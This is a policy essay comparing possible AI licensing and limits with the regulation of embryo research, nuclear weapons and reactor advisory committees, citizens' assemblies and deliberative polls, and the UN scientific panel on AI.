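Even if the definition covered embryo models, counting days would not work well for them. The law now counts 14 days from when the process of creating the embryo began, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025). But in 2023 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel grew models that resembled 14-day embryos after eight days in culture. A limit on models would have to be set by stage of development, which takes more judgment to identify than a date.

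Since 2008 ministers have been able to extend the legal definition of "embryo" by regulation if developments in science or medicine make this necessary or desirable. They don't appear to have done so for embryo models. HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 20 November 2024* (2024) record that its scientific committee had discussed the models the previous month. Earlier that year researchers and a fertility charity had published a voluntary code, under which an oversight committee reviews proposed work. A scientist who ignored the code might lose funding or reputation but would not be committing a crime.

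### What a similar limit for AI would need

A comparable AI law would need a quantity that developers must record and inspectors can check, and a licensing body with the power to refuse licences. It would also have to apply to everyone, regardless of who funds the work, and let the legislature set the maximum.

A suitable quantity to limit is harder to find for AI than it was for embryos. Human embryos develop on roughly the same schedule everywhere, so 14 days marked the same stage of development in 2016 as in 1990. Training operations can be counted as easily as days, but a fixed compute threshold allows more capable models each year as training methods improve. A count of days can fail in the same way, since the embryo models reached the day-14 stage in eight days.

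A licence would also have to cover more than the original developer. The HFEA licenses a project in a particular place, and the researcher destroys the embryo when the project ends. A trained AI model outlasts the project, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it elsewhere or train it further. British law prohibits both creating and keeping an embryo without a licence. An AI law would need a similar rule on possession, but enforcing it against copies of a file would be much harder.

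The largest difference between embryo research and AI may be timing. An AI limit near the current frontier would stop work that companies are already doing, so they would fight it before it passed. A higher limit would meet less resistance, but companies might reach it within a few years. The HFEA had been issuing licences for about 25 years before anyone kept an embryo alive to day 13. An AI regulator would probably have much less time to train its inspectors.

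## Nuclear technology: expert committees overruled, written into law and set against each other

Britain's embryo regulator can refuse a licence, but expert committees on nuclear weapons and nuclear power have usually had to persuade someone else to act on their advice. An American president rejected one committee's advice on the hydrogen bomb, and a federal agency approved a reactor that another committee had doubts about. Congress then made the second committee's review compulsory but did not give it a veto. In 2011, two German commissions examined the same reactors, and parliament followed the advice of the commission that had no reactor engineers.

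### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the Second World War a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), ran the American nuclear weapons programme. By law it had a nine-member General Advisory Committee. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired it. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the AEC asked the committee whether the United States should respond with an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super.

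A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, so designers can make the explosion bigger by adding more of it. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) expected the weapon to be some hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs. It thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but its members still opposed the bomb.

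Eight of the nine attended the meeting. Glenn Seaborg was in Europe, but had written beforehand that, much as he disliked the idea, he couldn't conclude that the country should hold back. The other eight agreed that it would be wrong to commit to an all-out effort then. In the same report they urged the AEC to work harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so they weren't opposed to nuclear weapons in general. They disagreed about how firmly to renounce the hydrogen bomb, and each side attached an annex.

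Oppenheimer, James Conant, Hartley Rowe, Cyril Smith, Lee DuBridge and Oliver Buckley signed the majority annex. They argued that the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage, because the weapon's destructive power had no upper limit and it might become a weapon of genocide. If the Soviet Union built one, they argued, the large American stock of atomic bombs would allow a comparably effective reprisal. They also thought the United States could set an example of restraint by not building the weapon.

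Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who signed the minority annex, called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they made the American commitment depend on the Soviet response. They proposed that the president invite other countries to pledge not to develop such weapons. Even without inspectors, the United States could probably detect another country's test, and it could retaliate against a violation with atomic bombs. Despite its harsher language, the annex was closer to an enforceable limit than the majority's proposal because it included ways to detect and respond to a violation. But a test would reveal a violation only after most of the work was done.

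The majority was also less clear about what it wanted to rule out. It wrote that a super bomb "should never be produced", and in the next sentence opposed demonstrating one until world opinion changed. This caused Oppenheimer trouble at his 1954 security hearing, excerpted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. He testified that the committee had told the AEC its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent, but conceded that the annex opposed the whole programme and not only a crash effort. His opposition to the bomb was among the original charges, and the AEC revoked his security clearance after the hearing, which shows that members of an advisory committee can suffer for their advice even though no one has to follow it.

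The five AEC commissioners split three to two against an all-out programme. In a memorandum to President Truman, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they acknowledged that the question could not "be finally resolved within the Commission". The Joint Chiefs of Staff and influential members of Congress wanted the hydrogen bomb. Truman asked the secretaries of state and defence and the AEC's chairman to advise him, and met them for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. According to one participant, he asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, was told they could, and said in that case the United States had no choice. He announced that day that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue, and in March he approved an accelerated programme.

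The committee had said that the Soviet Union might or might not build a hydrogen bomb within a decade, and that the United States could live with a Soviet bomb. Truman therefore disagreed with the committee mostly about which risk to accept. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed a weapons laboratory, later judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice was basically correct. He may be right about the military balance. But Soviet scientists were already working on hydrogen bombs in 1949 and tested a full-scale design in 1955, so American restraint alone probably would not have stopped them.

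### The Fermi reactor

The AEC had another outside panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which judged the safety of proposed reactors. In January 1956 a group of electricity companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build one, named after Enrico Fermi, on Lake Erie about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. It would be a fast breeder, which produces at least as much fuel as it uses. Its coolant would be liquid sodium, which carries heat well but can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

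Nobody had run a fast breeder of that size. The AEC's small experimental breeder had partly melted in November 1955, when a test went wrong in about two seconds. Mazuzan and Walker's *Insuring Against Catastrophe* and the later chapters of their history of nuclear regulation describe the committee's response. On 6 June 1956 the committee wrote that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to assure the public's safety at that site. It had found no proof that the design was unsafe, but it wanted experiments to show that the reactor would lose power as it heated up, and that melted fuel could not collect at the bottom and restart the chain reaction. It also wanted the AEC to speed up a larger experimental reactor, which was not due to start until 1959.

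Harvey Brooks, who chaired the subcommittee on the project, said that the committee should take the most conservative view of the hazard, and the AEC should then decide how likely an accident it was willing to accept, given the project's national importance. This was sensible provided the AEC could weigh the hazard against the project's importance fairly, but Congress had told it to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction.

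The company amended its application to include many of the tests the committee wanted. The AEC's staff thought the remaining problems could be solved in time, and in early August the commissioners voted three to one to approve a conditional construction permit, which required the company to settle the safety questions before it could operate the reactor. The committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, told his colleagues he did not think the AEC had gone against their advice, because it had tied the project to further research. "Overruled" is therefore a little strong, although one commissioner admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety.

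The secrecy angered Congress most. Thomas Murray, the dissenting commissioner, had read out the committee's conclusions at a budget hearing. When the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC asked for the whole letter, the AEC wanted it kept confidential. It refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy. Three labour unions challenged the permit. An appeals court sided with them in 1960, but in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the AEC could wait until the operating-licence stage to make its final safety finding.

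### The law of 1957

Senator Clinton Anderson, who had led the fight for the letter, proposed putting the safety committee into law. The AEC objected that publication would make its advisers less candid and that a hearing for every licence would cause delay. The agency gave way because Anderson attached his changes to a bill it badly wanted. That bill limited the companies' liability for a nuclear accident and committed the government to pay up to $500 million in damages above their private insurance. General Electric had told Congress that without such protection it would stop work on a large reactor near Chicago.

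Experts could say very little about how much protection the public needed. In March 1957, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory sent the AEC a study of hypothetical accidents at a large reactor. The worst accident they examined would have killed up to 3,400 people and caused about $7 billion in property damage. Many of the specialists they consulted declined to estimate how likely an accident was, and the researchers warned that the estimates they did get had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

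| Type of accident | Estimated chance per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Core damage, with no release from the reactor vessel | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Release from the vessel, but not from the containment building | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Major release outside the building | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 billion |

The Brookhaven researchers used the most pessimistic estimate of the chance of a major release and assumed 100 reactors and 3,000 deaths per accident. That gave one accident every thousand years, or an average of three deaths a year, which they expressed as a one in 50 million chance of death for each person. With the most optimistic estimate, the risk would have been 10,000 times lower. Congress's figure of $500 million had an even weaker basis, a staff director's suggestion to go halfway between zero and a billion.

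*Public Law 85-256* (U.S. Congress, 1957) gave the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards up to fifteen members, appointed by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for four-year terms. The committee had to review every application for a power or testing reactor, and the AEC had to publish the committee's report, except for classified material, and hold a public hearing. Representative Chet Holifield also wanted to forbid the AEC to license a reactor after an adverse report, which he said would give the committee "some teeth", but the House overwhelmingly rejected his amendment.

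The AEC could still approve a reactor that the committee opposed, but it could no longer hide the opposition. Within about two months of this change, *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957), the committee's report on a test reactor near Sandusky, Ohio, included one member's separate recommendation against the site. The AEC also kept promoting the industry it regulated until 1975, when a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing.

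The committee had no veto, but publicity gave it influence. *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) describes a 1959 review of a reactor at Piqua, Ohio, in which the committee said it could not consider the project free of undue hazard without stronger containment. The applicant agreed to add it. The committee reported that the NRC had adopted or would adopt about 85% of its recommendations from the 2023 fiscal year in full, and the rest in part. These figures are self-reported and don't show how important each recommendation was, but they suggest that an agency finds it awkward to ignore a technical objection that its opponents can quote in court.

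### The accident of 1966

The statutory committee examined the Fermi reactor again before it started up in 1963. *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) considered an application to run the plant at no more than one megawatt of heat, a tiny fraction of its design power. This limit fitted the gradual start the committee had asked for in 1956.

On 5 October 1966, while operators were raising the power, a piece of zirconium sheet came loose near the bottom of the reactor and blocked the flow of sodium coolant. Fuel in two assemblies partly melted. The designers had added the zirconium late in the project, as a precaution in case fuel melted. The containment held, and the accident didn't harm the public. The reactor ran again from 1970 and closed permanently in 1972.

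Brooks had predicted something of this kind in 1956, when he wrote that new technologies always produce surprises, often in details that seem trivial, and that the best reason to build a prototype first was to find them. The committee was right to doubt that anyone understood the design well enough, though the AEC's staff could reply that the containment coped with the accident, as they had expected. The accident also shows the limits of the 1957 reform, since the loose metal went undetected despite compulsory review and a published report.

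### The attempt to narrow the committee's work

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to cut the committee's functions to the legal minimum and focus its reviews on novel issues. The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page states that this minimum is reviewing new reactors and proposed safety standards. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so the committee must still review each application. The American biosecurity board has no comparable protection, because its statute doesn't require it to review particular experiments.

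On 12 November 2026 the NRC announced a rule to carry out the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The rule focuses the safety committee on first-of-a-kind designs, emerging safety problems and other matters where its expertise is most useful. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the rule. It takes effect 75 days after publication unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments, so it can't apply before late January 2027. In a September letter to the NRC, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had asked what part the safety committee played in 27 rule changes under the order.

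The case for narrowing the reviews is modest. Bowen and colleagues found that for eight licences issued since 2000, the committee's review took an average of 2.5 months out of 85, or about 3%. For two recent construction permits, its share was 10% to 13%. They agree that a second or third copy of an approved design may not need a full review, but they want the committee to decide when to skip it. If the commissioners decided, they would depend on staff who might prefer to avoid scrutiny, and Trump had dismissed one commissioner without cause. Richard Meserve, one of the three authors, used to chair the NRC, so he has some attachment to the existing system. Their argument is still persuasive, because a regulator that can choose when its critics examine its work has a reason to choose easy cases.

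### Germany's two commissions

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Germany had 17 reactors, which an earlier government had legislated in 2002 to phase out. Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition had extended their operating lives only months before the accident. The government responded to Fukushima within days by ordering the seven oldest reactors to shut down for three months. An eighth was already out of service.

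The government also asked two groups for advice. The Reactor Safety Commission, a standing panel of technical experts, examined how far each plant could withstand events worse than those it was built for, such as stronger earthquakes, higher floods, longer power cuts and aircraft crashes. It had about two months and relied heavily on information from the operators. In May it reported that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against floods and loss of power. No plant reached the commission's highest grade of robustness in every category, and it found no proof that some of the oldest could survive the crash of even a small aircraft. It didn't recommend that Germany give up nuclear power.

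The second group, the Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply, had 17 members, including former politicians, church leaders, academics, a chemical executive and a trade unionist, but no reactor engineers. Some members held that a nuclear catastrophe could be so large and long-lasting that nobody should weigh it against ordinary benefits. Others wanted to compare the risks and benefits of every source of energy. The members didn't settle this disagreement, but they could all support an exit because they believed Germany had less dangerous alternatives. On 30 May the commission recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade.

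On 30 June parliament followed the Ethics Commission and voted by 513 to 79 to amend the Atomic Energy Act. The amendment closed eight reactors permanently and set closing dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022. An energy crisis delayed the final three closures until April 2023. The Ethics Commission is unlikely to have caused the decision, because the government had picked the first reactors to shut before either group reported and already faced strong public opposition to nuclear power. The Commission probably helped the government justify reversing its policy soon after it had extended the reactors' lives.

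The two reports are compatible because one dealt mainly with what the reactors could withstand, and the other with whether the country should accept the remaining danger. A reactor can be safer than Fukushima and still carry a risk that citizens don't want, especially if they think they can replace the reactor. Germany's Constitutional Court accepted this reasoning in 2016, when it held that parliament could speed up the exit after Fukushima without any new finding that German reactors were dangerous. It also required compensation for some of the companies' losses, and the government later agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion. However, judges ruled that the state of Hesse had acted unlawfully when it closed the two reactors at Biblis in the emergency shutdown of March 2011, partly because it had not heard their owner first.

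Deciding what risk to accept still requires facts, including those about the alternatives. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha later found that most of the social cost of Germany's nuclear exit came from air pollution, because fossil-fuel power stations replaced much of the lost electricity. The Ethics Commission's conclusion depended on replacing nuclear power with something less harmful, and for some years Germany partly failed to do that.

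A panel deciding whether an AI model is "safe enough" faces both kinds of question. Evaluators can test what a model does, but they have no special authority to say how much extra danger the public should accept in return for a better model. Giving the questions to separate bodies, as Germany did, at least makes it easier to see which question people are arguing about.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

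In 1956, McCullough told Congress that there were "no standards by which we can judge reactors" yet, but the AEC licensed them anyway, case by case. People who want to license advanced AI often point to nuclear power, and opponents usually answer that engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands AI. That is true of modern reactors, but it was much less true in 1956. A lack of settled standards is therefore a weaker objection to licensing AI than it may seem, though without them a great deal depends on who makes the judgments. Good standards can also take a long time to develop. American engineers had a code for ordinary boilers and pressure vessels from 1915, but extending it to nuclear ones took from 1955 to 1963.

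A reactor needed one permit to be built and another to operate. The nearest equivalents for AI would be approval to train a model and to release it. But an unfuelled reactor can't melt down, so regulators could safely leave some safety questions until the second stage. A newly trained model can already help with research or carry out tasks inside its developer, so an AI regulator would have to settle more safety questions before training. The Fermi project also suggests that a conditional first approval creates pressure to grant the second. The company had spent $8 million even before it received its construction permit.

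Inspection is easier for nuclear power than for AI. A plant stays in one place, the NRC stations inspectors at every operating site, and international inspectors can weigh and count nuclear material. An AI inspector could visit a data centre and measure its computing power, but couldn't tell from this what a model can do or whether someone has copied it. Fermi and Rabi expected that other countries could detect a hydrogen bomb test, but a dangerous AI experiment might leave no sign that outsiders could detect.

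Like early nuclear power, advanced AI has few developers. The AEC had issued only two construction permits under its power programme before Fermi's, and today only a few companies train the most capable models. But the AEC also controlled the fuel, because the federal government owned all the enriched uranium in the country until 1964. AI companies can buy or rent chips from private suppliers, and they need fewer each year for a given result. A licensing system that covers a few companies now might have to cover many more within several years, including some that start from a model anyone can download.

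In 1957 Congress could also offer reactor builders a limit on their liability, which they wanted so badly that they supported the bill even though it required safety reviews and public hearings. AI companies already sell their models without comparable protection, so lawmakers have less to offer them in exchange for accepting a licence.

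## Citizens' assemblies: from recommendation to law, and their use on AI

A citizens' assembly considers the same kind of question as Germany's Ethics Commission, how much risk to accept, but its members are drawn by lot rather than chosen by the government. Assemblies helped change Ireland's constitution and shaped part of a French climate law. Assemblies on AI have made many recommendations, but these have so far led to almost no rules.

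### How an assembly works

Belgium's 2024 panel on AI followed the usual procedure, which the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU (2024) describes in detail in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*. The organisers posted 16,200 letters to people chosen at random, and 1,170 of them, about 7%, agreed to take part. A second draw picked 60 of these volunteers, balanced by region, language, age, sex and social background. Flanders was due 34 of the 60 seats and got 36. The organisers gave extra seats to people under 25 and sent half the letters to people in less favourable circumstances, who volunteer less often. Members received €320 each, and free child care if they needed it.

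Balancing corrects only for traits that the organisers can measure, so the 93% who didn't sign up may have been less interested in AI than the volunteers, or more afraid of it.

The panel met for three weekends. Members watched demonstrations of 15 AI applications, questioned specialists, and worked in small groups with facilitators. They drafted nine messages and approved each one almost unanimously.

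AI companies have mostly used a different format, the deliberative poll. As in a citizens' assembly, participants read balanced briefings, talk in small groups and question experts, but they don't write joint recommendations. They answer the same questionnaire before and after the discussion, and researchers compare the answers to see how people's views change once they know more.

### The case against leaving limits to experts

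As with Germany's reactors, technical estimates of AI's risks don't settle how much risk the public should accept, or who should bear it. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has long argued that ordinary people should help decide such questions, including in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), written with Sorota and Tang. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers called on "economists, policymakers and technology leaders" to steer AI for society's benefit. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore objected that their statement included society only as a beneficiary. *AI governance*, by DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes assemblies, adds that politicians can't settle these questions alone either.

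Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, make a more strategic case in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but each player will cooperate only if confident that the others will too. Suppose slowing down together is worth 4 to each of two companies, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A company should then slow down if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators hired by the companies, using thresholds the companies set, can't provide that confidence. They want an assembly independent of both companies and governments to act as a witness everyone can believe.

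Assembly members might well be impartial, but they would still depend on technical evaluators to tell them what a company was doing. The argument also depends on the payoffs. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, a company gains by racing even when it is certain its rival will hold back, so no amount of assurance is enough. Anyone who expects a decisive advantage from being first probably sees the payoffs that way.

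The most serious objection to assemblies is that nobody voted for their members. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that giving an assembly real power would require everyone else to defer blindly to a few strangers. *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026) quotes her conclusion: "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." Her argument is a strong reason not to let an assembly make law.

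The objection is much weaker if an assembly only advises legislators or puts a question to all voters. In 2005, for example, British Columbia held a referendum on its assembly's proposal for a new voting system. The proposal won 57.7% of the vote but failed because the government had required 60%.

Assemblies are also slow. The Belgian organisers sent their letters on 9 January 2024 and the panel finished on 21 April, 103 days later. The 90-day wait between models that Amodei proposes would have ended by then, so an assembly could hardly rule on individual models. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests a sensible way round this. An assembly would set the bounds of emergency action in advance, specialists and officials would diagnose the problem and respond, and an assembly would later judge whether they had stayed within those bounds.

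### Ireland: one question and a referendum

Irish voters put a near-total ban on abortion into their constitution in 1983, so only another referendum could remove it. In 2016 parliament created a Citizens' Assembly to consider the ban and four other subjects. A polling company recruited 99 members to match the population, and a Supreme Court judge, Mary Laffoy, chaired it. Parliament's resolution required the government to respond to every recommendation. If the government accepted one that needed a referendum, it also had to say when it expected to hold the vote.

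The members spent five weekends on abortion and voted by secret ballot in April 2017. About 87% voted against keeping the constitutional ban in full, and 64% favored allowing abortion for any reason. Most of that 64% split between a 12-week limit and a 22-week limit. A parliamentary committee studied the recommendations and chose 12 weeks. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters approved the constitutional change, and parliament passed a law with the 12-week limit that December, about two years after the assembly began work on the issue.

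Campaigners had been building support for change for decades, so the assembly was not the only cause of the change. But it seems to have shown cautious politicians that ordinary people would accept a more liberal law than many of them had dared to propose. The assembly also recommended fixed-term parliaments, but no referendum on that proposal followed.

### France: 149 proposals and a promise

President Emmanuel Macron set up the French Citizens' Convention for Climate in 2019, after mass protests that began over fuel taxes. Its 150 members, drawn by lot, had to find fair ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. Macron promised to send their proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations. The members delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron rejected three within days, including a tax on dividends and a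 lower motorway speed limit.

How many of the rest France adopted depends on what counts as adoption. In early 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had adopted only about 10% as written. A later study by researchers at the London School of Economics found that about a fifth had been fully implemented and about half had been implemented partially or in modified form. By that study's figures, France adopted about 30 proposals if only full implementation counts, or more than 100 if partial and modified implementation count too, as the government preferred.

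The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. The climate law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours, which in practice affected only a few routes. The proposal could therefore be described either as adopted or as mostly removed by parliament. In February 2021, before the law passed, the convention's members had given the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

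Macron's promise had no legal force, and he couldn't have bound parliament. The Irish government promised only to respond, but voters then decided a single question that it couldn't quietly water down. Ministries and parliament considered the French proposals one at a time, which gave opponents many chances to weaken them. Landemore cites both countries as proof that citizens' assemblies work. France shows that citizens can write detailed policy, but it is poor evidence that a government will enact it.

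### Belgium's panel on AI

The Belgian panel began about eleven weeks after the EU institutions had agreed on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, too late to influence its main terms. The panel's task was to describe a general vision for AI in Europe. *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Missions Publiques, one of the organisers, says the members wanted stricter rules than the Act's on deepfakes and on human involvement in decisions. They also wanted Europe to be able to force companies to withdraw AI systems that broke its rules. They said that specialists should be independent, public and purely advisory, and that elected officials should make the final decisions.

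Nobody had a duty to act on this work. A foreign ministry representative guaranteed that it would reach politicians, and officials gave feedback at a ceremony in May. Petit and Oleart, who attended all three weekends, don't identify any rule that changed as a result.

Members did come to view AI more favourably. Their average agreement with the statement "I trust artificial intelligence" rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. But there was no comparison group, and according to Petit and Oleart, the organisers changed the speakers for the last session to "re-balance" the discussion because they were concerned that members had been too critical of AI in the early ones. The more than 40 experts came mainly from universities, consultancies and business, and none came from trade unions or digital rights groups.

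Petit and Oleart call the panel "citizenwashing", meaning that it lent public approval to existing policies. That may be too harsh, since its members asked for stricter rules on some points. But the change of speakers makes the rise in trust hard to interpret, because it could reflect either better knowledge of AI or a more favourable set of speakers.

### Deliberative polls with AI companies

Meta, which develops AI models, has worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on several polls. The 2023 forum on chatbots had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and another 1,108 people answered the questionnaires without deliberating. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta chose the countries and that participants came from a polling company's volunteer panels. Only 39% of the people invited to deliberate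 did so, while 74% of the comparison group completed the second survey. The two groups may therefore have differed in ways that the weighting didn't correct.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that participants became more positive about AI in each of ten national samples from 2023 to 2025. Five of those samples show the range.

| Sample | Saw AI's impact on their lives as positive, before | After |
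|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2023 | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| United States, 2023 | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| India, 2024 | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| South Africa, 2024 | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| United States, 2025 | 38.2% | 47.2% |

The 2025 American group was still less positive after deliberating than the 2023 group had been before. Deliberation changed opinions, but by less than the difference between the two years.

Deliberation can make people more cautious about AI. In a November 2025 forum, 319 Americans discussed who should decide how people use AI glasses in public. Support for having no rules fell from 35.8% to 24.3%, while support for letting governments decide rose from 31.6% to 38.9%. Most of that rise probably came from undecided people making up their minds, because the share with no opinion fell by about as much and the average score barely moved. Far more participants, 67.9%, wanted users to decide for themselves.

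Six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere, joined another forum that month, on AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. Its 503 participants in the United States and India were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but wanted safeguards, such as final approval by the user, for medical and financial ones. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, Cohere's chief AI officer says the results underscore the importance of what the company was already focusing on. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) calls public consultation an important step but lists no product or policy changes and no duty to make any. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) had already described public feedback as a complement to the advice the company gets from experts and others when it develops its own policies.

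Anthropic went further in a 2023 experiment, working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to collect principles from about 1,000 Americans and train a model on them. Landemore reports that the model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise about respecting disability rights to those it used for its Claude 3 models. This changed a rule, but the change was small and the company was free to reverse it. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new set of principles for Claude, written by a small internal team with some outside advice. OpenAI also paid ten teams in 2023 to test ways of collecting public input, but Landemore, who advised that programme, says it never came close to what the company's reach could support.

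### Public bodies and a global assembly

In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law, which covers automated decisions in areas such as jobs and housing. The poll had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. At about the same time, the state's governor asked business, education and consumer advocates to negotiate a replacement for the law that legislators could pass. They agreed on a plan five months later, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. No one in government had promised to act on the poll.

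Snohomish County in Washington state asked its assembly a narrower question, how the county government should use AI. Forty residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. This design has a better chance of changing rules because the county can adopt the proposals itself, but the county has no power over how companies train their models.

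National governments have been slower. In Ireland, a jury of 24 people organised by a patients' group called for strong legislation on AI in healthcare (The Irish Times, *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, 2025). A parliamentary committee then recommended a full citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report, and was still asking for one in its second (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In French-speaking Switzerland, a university's AI centre, rather than a government, convened 40 citizens, who produced 20 proposals in November 2025 (EPFL AI Center, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

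A global citizens' assembly on AI is still only planned. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a global body that was then being set up, but its first subject was climate. The campaign behind Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* was still designing community assemblies in September 2026.

Landemore would start faster, with a worldwide consultation that AI companies run through their chatbots. Online discussions between people would follow, then national assemblies and a final global one. She accepts that no court could enforce the resulting "constitution", and compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint research or supplies of chips. Losing chips would be a serious penalty, but only governments could impose it, and it would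 be hard to use against the United States, which has the most influence over the supply.

### Which of the six steps an assembly can supply

An assembly can judge the parts of a finding that depend on values, such as whether a given risk is worth taking. It could also provide some evidence of the "strong public buy-in" that the Statement on Superintelligence demands. It can help set a specific limit if experts first set out workable options, as the Irish members showed when they voted on numbers of weeks. For AI, members might choose between a maximum yearly chance of catastrophe of one in 10,000 and one in a million, but an inspector couldn't apply either limit without a reliable way to estimate the risk.

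Legal authority has to come from outside the assembly or review board. In Cambridge, the city council turned its review board's advice into an ordinance within seven weeks, and in Ireland, voters and parliament provided the authority. An assembly can recommend inspections and fines, but it has no inspectors and can't fine anyone, so it does little to detect or penalize violations.

Citizens' assemblies may be more useful for revising limits on AI. Belgium's German-speaking community has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. The council chooses subjects for new assemblies, and the community's parliament must discuss the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any. A similar council could review an AI limit every year or two and require legislators to explain publicly why they had kept it, changed it or let it lapse.

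## The United Nations AI panel compared with the ozone treaty's panels

The permanent citizens' council in Belgium's German-speaking community can make a parliament give reasons for rejecting a recommendation. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lacks even that power, and governments may do nothing about its reports. The expert panels under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, can't give orders either, but governments have repeatedly turned their findings into binding limits. The treaty requires governments to review its limits on a fixed schedule in light of those findings, and lets them tighten most limits without ratifying anything new.

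### What the UN panel may do

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, sets out the AI panel's mandate, which excludes military AI. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and none may work for the UN. They must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and can add briefs on particular subjects. Their job is to analyse existing research, and the resolution gives them no right to test a model or see a company's records.

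The panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others that lasts up to two days. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the Dialogue isn't a regulatory body, and the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution in August 2025 without a vote. American opposition was open by 12 February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members, and the United States demanded a recorded vote. The Secretary-General had proposed 40 names from more than 2,600 applicants. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said helped manage a state-owned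 bank.

The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate" and warned against attempts to regulate or stifle AI. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, quoted an American official as saying the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence. This overstates the panel's power, because the panel has no authority over AI. But American opposition matters more than the 117 to 2 vote suggests, because American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading models.

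The panel's future is also insecure. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support it from existing resources and invited donations for the rest. The Assembly will review the panel in the session that starts in September 2027 and may then decide whether to continue it.

### The preliminary report

On 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting, the panel published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The first full report is due in 2027, according to a press release from the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026).

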